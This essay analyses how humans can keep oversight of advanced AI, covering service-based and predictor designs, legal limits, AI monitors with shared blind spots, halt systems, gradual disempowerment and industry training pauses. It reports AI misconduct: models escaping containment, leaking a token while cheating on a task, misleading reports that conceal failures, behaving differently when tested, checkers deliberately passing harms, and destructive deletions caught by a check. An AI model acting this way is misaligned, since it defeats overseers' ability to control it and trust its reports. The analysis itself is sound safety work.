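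Even an AI that only gives advice might recommend that it be allowed to act on its own. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is itself an unusually effective resource for the person asking it for a plan. If a hospital manager asks how to shorten the waiting list, the best plan may well be to let the AI run the bookings. The manager can refuse, but will then have to explain the longer wait to patients.

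### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether superhuman abilities required a single, all-purpose agent. He proposed thinking of AI as a growing collection of services. A translation program might contain a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry, but it translates a text and then stops. For an engineering project, one program could discuss the client's wishes, another turn them into specifications, and others generate and test designs, while people would choose what to build. The collection would include services for developing new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself.

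Drexler also responded to the economic argument. He expected people to hand over decisions to AI when speed matters, as in guiding missiles or trading shares. But a government or company setting its strategy usually has time to think. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options and let people choose, without much delay.

Claude Code's users fit this prediction fairly well, since they make most of the planning decisions and leave most of the execution to the agent. But choosing between plans gives people real control only if they can tell good plans from bad ones. Drexler wanted advisers to set out costs and risks without pushing the client towards any option, but admitted that competition might favour advisers whose messages were merely appealing.

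Drexler expected the components of AI systems to specialise. Instead, companies built general models that can translate, program and answer medical questions, and they often get a specialised service by giving the same model different instructions. This makes it easier to turn a service into an agent. Drexler had already acknowledged that there was "no bright line" between services and agents, and that a collection of services able to build any software could also build a dangerous agent. He thought somebody would probably do so unless others actively prevented it. His report makes a good argument that the world could do without general agents, but gives little reason to expect that people will choose not to build them.

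### Bengio's scientist

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. They foresee it helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping to build more intelligent AI safely.

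The design treats what people write as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to imitate. Suppose a thousand web pages recommend a vitamin for colds. An ordinary language model learns to produce similar text. Scientist AI would record that a thousand pages recommend the vitamin and separately estimate whether it works, allowing for the possibility that many of the writers sell it. When the data cannot settle a question, the system would look for the experiment likely to reduce its uncertainty most, and people would decide whether to run it. Choosing experiments this way recovers part of the advantage that Gwern attributed to agents.

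Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add a training rule that developers must never reward the predictor for what happens after it releases a prediction. Otherwise, a system rewarded for accurate forecasts of bank failures might learn to issue a forecast that comes true because it starts a panic. Developers could still add the later events to the data for a future training run, but only as facts to explain.

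A separate program, the guardrail, would decide whether to release each answer. It asks the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out, p₁, and if it does not, p₀. It withholds the answer when

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where α is a limit that the designers choose. With α = 1, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 1 per cent, because the left side is about 2.3. It would allow one that raised the chance from 20 to 25 per cent, where the left side is only about 0.3, although that adds more risk in absolute terms. The formula suits catastrophes that are very unlikely to begin with, but designers would need a much lower limit for common harms.

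The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such errors. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not based on measurements of a working system. The paper also gives requirements, but no finished method, for the crucial step of separating claims from facts.

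Donors are paying for the early work. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to develop the idea, started with about $30 million, a small sum by the standards of leading AI companies. The most likely commercial customers are companies that want to run agents and fear an expensive accident. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the predictor could help check an agent's proposal to install a software patch. It would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty before the patch was installed, and other, partly independent controls would also check the action.

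To do this well, the predictor would have to foresee the effects of whatever a capable agent might try, so it would need to be nearly as capable as the agent. Building such a predictor may be difficult without training that rewards results in the world. Companies would also have to run two powerful systems. A good guardrail could make agents much safer, but it would automate the review, much as the automatic check in Claude Code does, so people would keep their part in the decision only if the company still asked them.

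Nothing in the predictor itself would stop a user from turning it into an agent. As the 2025 paper explains, the user could ask which action would best achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent misuse. The 2026 safety argument covers only dangers that arise within the predictor, not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around it.

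### A legal limit on agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, approaches the question through law. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable, but it is narrow and does not act on its own. Aguirre would let companies build powerful tools with one or two of the three properties, but would prohibit systems that combine all three at a high level.

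Customers already pay for narrow tools, so this plan needs no new funding for them. It would make systems with all three properties more expensive by holding their developers strictly liable for harm. Performance would suffer on long, varied work that a person now gives to a general agent. A company could still use tools for each part of that work, but somebody would have to divide it into parts and connect them.

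Autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add after a sale, because a user with a general model needs only a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step. If a law applied only to finished agents, regulators would have to find everyone who wrote such a program. Aguirre therefore also proposes limits on the computing power that developers may use to train and run the largest systems. These are easier to enforce because the necessary chips are expensive and few companies make them. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so governments would have to keep lowering the limits or the limits would gradually stop working. A country that adopted them when others did not would also lose business to those countries.

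### Agents that people can work with

Some people who want to preserve the human role still want AI to take the initiative. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Ben Shneiderman recalls several public debates in 1997 with Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes wanted software agents to take the initiative based on their users' interests. Shneiderman wanted users to see what the software could do and choose each action themselves, and he still expected "supertools" to prevail over artificial teammates. Coding has since moved towards Maes's position.

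Unger and Narayanan accept agents but want "white box" ones, whose work people can correct partway through. They think AI can seldom show its intermediate steps outside programming because it has learned mostly from finished products. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without the sketches and revisions, may produce a convincing new painting but cannot show how to make it step by step. Training white box agents for professions other than programming would therefore require records of work in progress.

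They also want agents that respond fast enough for a conversation. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, people would stop discussing the work with them and start delegating it. Slow agents have the same effect, because a user will sensibly start other agents while waiting and end up managing them.

Faster agents would help with this, but they could also increase the pressure to remove the person. Suppose someone takes two minutes to consider each result. If the agent needs 20 minutes, the person accounts for 9 per cent of each round's time. If it needs ten seconds, the person accounts for 92 per cent, so an employer who wants the work done sooner has much more to gain by cutting the person out. The faster agent makes real collaboration possible, but only an employer who values what the person contributes will want to pay for it.

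Unger and Narayanan expect businesses to fund their plan, and report that a small but growing number are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. That would make the plan the easiest to start, because it needs no treaty or new theory of AI. Systems built this way would perform less well wherever the best method is one that people cannot follow, as it often is in chess. The plan also does the least to prevent autonomy. Users who get tired of reading the intermediate steps can ignore them, and employers can use the records of skilled work to train agents that work without showing their steps.

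### Making people more intelligent

Engelbart did not expect to raise anyone's native intelligence, but some people now want to improve the brain itself so that humans can keep up with machines, or at least understand them better. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to halt work on superhuman AI, think that more intelligent people might eventually find a way to build it safely. Improving the brain would avoid the main weakness of tool AI, because the added ability would be part of the person and nobody could run it without them.

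The available genetic methods for raising human intelligence are weak. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have a laboratory score their embryos for genetic variants associated with intelligence. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average one. Better genetic data could increase this gain, and selection over several generations could increase it much more, but each generation takes decades. Editing many genes at once might work faster, but nobody yet knows how to do it safely in an embryo, let alone in an adult's brain.

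Brain implants have made more visible progress, mainly in restoring lost abilities. Willett and colleagues (2023) implanted electrodes in a woman who could not speak clearly because of motor neurone disease, and a computer turned her attempted speech into text at 62 words a minute. This was a remarkable result for her, but ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so a healthy person would gain nothing from the implant. A faster connection would not necessarily help people think, either, because an engineer checking an agent's work can already receive far more text than they can understand.

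Even if biological enhancement worked, it would probably arrive too late to help oversee advanced AI. A child conceived through embryo selection in 2027 would turn 25 in the early 2050s. AI coding assistants went from suggesting the next line to completing whole tasks in about five years. Enhanced people could help only if a treatment that works on adults arrived within a few years, or if governments delayed the AI by decades.

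## What does the history predict for oversight of advanced AI?

Human enhancement is unlikely to come in time to help, so people will have to oversee advanced AI with roughly the abilities they have now. Some patterns in the history of automation are regular enough to support testable predictions about how that oversight will work.

### From approvals to audits

People will probably approve fewer individual actions and review more plans, and later they will mostly read samples and audits. Mortgage underwriters and Claude Code users have already moved partway in this direction, and Utah has scheduled the same change for its doctors.

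AI developers are doing something similar with their own training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI hopes these documents will become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. The reader of a safety case judges an argument about millions of actions while seeing almost none of them.

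Each step reduces the work of review but makes some problems easier to miss. Reviewing a plan helps only if the agent follows it, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. A random sample measures common errors well but will rarely include a one-off disastrous action. An auditor who reads one in every thousand actions, after they have been taken, has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing it.

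This prediction would be wrong if, at the end of 2028, most leading coding agents again asked for approval of individual actions by default. Asking for approval of only a few high-stakes actions wouldn't count against it, since Anthropic already recommends that.

AI will probably also do more of the checking, as it does in Claude Code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's riskier work. One set of programs inspects everything a model produces and passes possible problems to automated investigators. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to human teams, who are supposed to pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is expensive,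 but no human staff could read so much. The prediction would be wrong if human review time per hour of agent work stopped falling for several years.

Formal human roles often last longer than the judgement they were meant to provide, as with the Dutch officials who reviewed benefit claims without knowing why the software had flagged them. But Anthropic dropped its default approval step once it had evidence that the step did little. The same prediction for advanced AI is therefore safer if it covers only roles that a law, an insurer or a contract requires. Tests with planted errors could refute it by showing that such reviewers still catch most of what a careful person with enough time would catch. Legislators could also refute it by promptly abolishing a required review that failed such a test.

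Rules that require human judgement should work best where failures are visible and somebody is liable for them. The EU's AI Act will provide a rough test of this. A job applicant seldom finds out that software wrongly rejected them, but someone injured by a faulty product knows they were hurt and can sue the manufacturer. So once the Act's duties apply, if inspectors plant errors to test reviewers, those checking AI in products should catch more than those checking hiring software. If they don't, visibility and liability probably matter less than the earlier cases suggest. The test is only rough because products and hiring differ in many other ways.

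### Three jobs

Oversight may mean catching errors, having authority over a system's goals, or being able to stop it. These are easy to confuse because one person has often done all three.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule operations. A second program may well be better than any manager at finding double bookings and missing blood tests. It can also predict what would happen if the hospital treated the sickest patients first or shortened the waiting list as fast as possible, but choosing between those policies isn't a matter of finding errors. The patients, the staff and the people who pay for the hospital have to live with the choice, which gives them a claim to make it even if they sometimes choose badly.

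OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman apply a similar idea to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. They think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what people want, if it were far beyond their understanding.

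An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows that people can detect an error without stopping it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a research model got out of its restricted training environment. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the shutdown had worked, a common mistake among people who supervise automation.

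OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central halt system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the halt system itself goes down. The second feature is probably more important, because a breakdown now stops the models instead of leaving them running. The 35 seconds start only when someone or something decides to act. If that decision had come in September as soon as the person acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes, nearly all of them spent noticing the problem.

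A machine can carry out a stop and can start one in an emergency. Keeping a valuable system switched off is a different kind of decision, because someone has to judge whose losses matter most. Suppose that ignoring a real failure would cost L and that halting the system costs D. Halting is worthwhile if the chance that the failure is real exceeds

D / L.

If L is $1 billion and halting an experiment costs $10 million, a 1 per cent suspicion is enough to justify halting it. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the same system and halting it costs $500 million, the suspicion has to reach 50 per cent. People can therefore keep the ability to halt a system but lose much of their freedom to do so.

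### AI as the overseer

Machines already catch some kinds of error well. Anthropic reports that in one long internal session, Claude queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips in the middle of training jobs, and an automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic also had the safety company Apollo Research design attacks to get past the check. After Anthropic used the results to strengthen the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

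Judging AI safety research may be harder for AI than recognizing a destructive command. A command that deletes a database looks much like earlier ones that did the same. But it may take years to learn whether a safety proposal was any good, so a model has few examples with known outcomes to learn from.

The lack of settled answers also makes such a judge hard to test. Suppose a company asks experts to choose the better proposal in each of 100 pairs, and a model agrees with them on 60. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the company tested ten models and reported only the best score, luck alone would produce a score of 60 or more about a quarter of the time. Even real agreement would show only that the model judges as the experts do, and the experts may be wrong.

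A company can try to make up for a weak checker by adding more of them, but this works poorly if they all fail on the same cases. Suppose a share s of errors is invisible to every model trained in a certain way, and each checker independently misses a share m of the rest. With k checkers, the share of errors that gets through is

s + (1 − s)·mᵏ.

With s = 5 per cent and m = 10 per cent, a single checker misses 14.5 per cent of errors. The middle column below shows what a company would expect from that figure if it assumed its checkers failed independently.

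| Checkers | Errors missed if failures are independent | Errors missed with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |

With three checking programs, the company would underestimate the errors by a factor of about 17. A fourth program would hardly help. A person who caught only 30 per cent of the remaining errors would cut them from 5.1 to about 3.6 per cent, despite being far worse than any of the programs at catching errors in general.

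There is some evidence that models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. But the people in Anthropic's experiment caught very few of the commands the check missed, so a person is not automatically a good second opinion. A company would have to test reviewers on the errors its programs miss, which is harder than testing them on errors in general because the company first has to find those errors.

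### Losing influence one step at a time

Even if every AI system were checked well, competition might still leave people with little say over how AI changes their lives. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI meets the usual conditions for evolution by natural selection. Systems differ, developers copy features of earlier systems into later ones, and some systems spread more widely than others. A company that lets an AI write its emails may later let it negotiate with suppliers, then set prices, because its rivals have done so. Hendrycks expects the systems that spread to be those that gain power and resources most effectively, including some that deceive people to do it.

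People can select the AI they prefer, but only for qualities they can see. Farmers turned wild cattle into placid ones by choosing which animals to breed, and customers could likewise favour AI that obeys them. But if customers can't tell an honest report from a merely convincing one, they will reward the convincing one, much as in the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also spread caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top", but admits that it works best for the company in the lead and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.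 In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence at the same time as the race towards better safety practices.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over society even without deceptive AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. A government funded by taxes on wages needs its citizens to be healthy and willing to work. If AI does the work and taxes on AI companies' profits fund the state, the government has less reason to listen to citizens. They could still vote, but they would have lost other kinds of pressure that help make votes count. This loss of influence could then spread from one area to another, for example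 if companies with few human workers used their money to shape the laws.

Norway is a counterexample, because its government earns a lot from oil and still answers to its voters. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen their institutions before they need them. Another reply is that people with well-aligned AI could ask it to warn them when they were losing influence and to represent their interests. For example, a tenant with an excellent AI lawyer may have more power against a landlord than tenants have now. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because each person or company can follow good advice and still take part in a competition that leaves everyone with less control.

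The history of automation only partly supports these arguments. Machines took over tasks far more often than they gained authority, so competition has often failed to remove people from decisions. Regulators, professions, courts or insurers usually prevented it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such institutions might stop protecting people, and the historical cases can't rule that out because they come from a time when the institutions still did. An early sign that Kulveit and colleagues were right would be a government that got most of its revenue from AI and became less responsive to its citizens.

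### Where the comparison breaks down

Earlier automation was narrow and had no aims that could conflict with its supervisors', so they had to worry about ignorance and faults but not about opposition. XCON, which configured Digital's computers, could put a part in the wrong cabinet but could not try to hide the mistake. The Patriot system's computer classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, but not because it wanted to shoot the aircraft down.

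Advanced AI may be harder to oversee than a thermostat. Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). TechSpot reports that one of the company's internal models published a researcher's access token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Someone had to look for the cheating, which no one has to do with a thermostat. Like o1's escape from its test environment, the incident does not prove that the model had lasting aims of its own.

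If a system behaves differently when it detects a test, its record under supervision is weaker evidence of how it will behave without supervision. This weakens planted errors, trial periods like Utah's and any other method that bases trust on past results. A checker with the same aims as the system it checks might also let a problem through deliberately. That would be worse than a shared blind spot, because the checker would be allowing the harmful cases in particular.

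Earlier programs were specialized, so an error in a credit-scoring program did not affect how hospitals dosed their patients. Many industries may now use the same few general-purpose models, so one fault could appear in all those industries at once, and in the programs that check the models.

The history may make oversight of advanced AI look harder than it will be in one respect. The operators Bainbridge described had dials and alarms, while a modern supervisor can ask a system to explain its plan, summarise the evidence against it and answer questions. Doctors using MYCIN could also ask why, but only about its rules. Being able to question a system more broadly helps if its explanations are accurate, so how well the history predicts oversight of advanced AI depends heavily on whether developers can make AI honest.

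### Paying to go slower

In 2026 several AI companies accepted delays for the sake of safety, which simple accounts of competition would not predict. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first pause over safety concerns. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had concluded that an unreleased model did. OpenAI therefore kept its commitment even though this delayed training, but according to Axios it was also rewriting the policy at the time.

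OpenAI paused work a second time after the failed shutdown. TechSpot reports that this pause covered training, evaluations and running the company's most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and done more adversarial testing. It also decided not to continue training the model involved.

Anthropic said in August that it did not need such a pause. A month later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. That counts somewhat against the idea that companies act only after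 visible failures, though OpenAI's failures had been very visible by then.

Amodei's November essay also outlines a law for frontier AI. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the creation of the next. Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might act so fast that people would finish criticising it too late, and the wait would give them time to do so.

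A waiting period would also limit how many generations of models could follow each other in a year, if each model had to help build the next. A 90-day wait allows about four, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment that it may extend. A limit of 26 generations a year would matter only once development had become extraordinarily fast. The developer could also keep using the previous model during the wait.

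In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely dangerous. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add a year to a year and a half. Amodei defends the 14-day wait by arguing that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors, since Anthropic had sold its first public shares earlier that month.

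David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep out competitors. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him arguing that large companies can afford the fixed costs but makers of small custom models cannot. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, and a company with $40 million would spend half.

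This is a strong objection to applying the whole plan to everyone. A law could exempt small models, but a newcomer would then take on the full burden at once when it reached the frontier, and safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, because a wait most burdens the company with the most advanced model and doesn't burden a company that adapts an existing model for its customers.

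Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even when they have obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. One reason is that a company cannot pay for damage greater than its own value, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the largest disasters.

Companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. A law would remove much of the antitrust risk and bind companies that refused to join. VandeHei and Allen note that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

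Until it does, Anthropic's waiting period is a fairly good test of how far competition decides the matter. If Anthropic extends the wait to 60 days while its rivals are free to wait less, economic pressure is weaker than the history of automation suggests. If it shortens the wait after a rival takes the lead, the pressure is about as strong as that history suggests.
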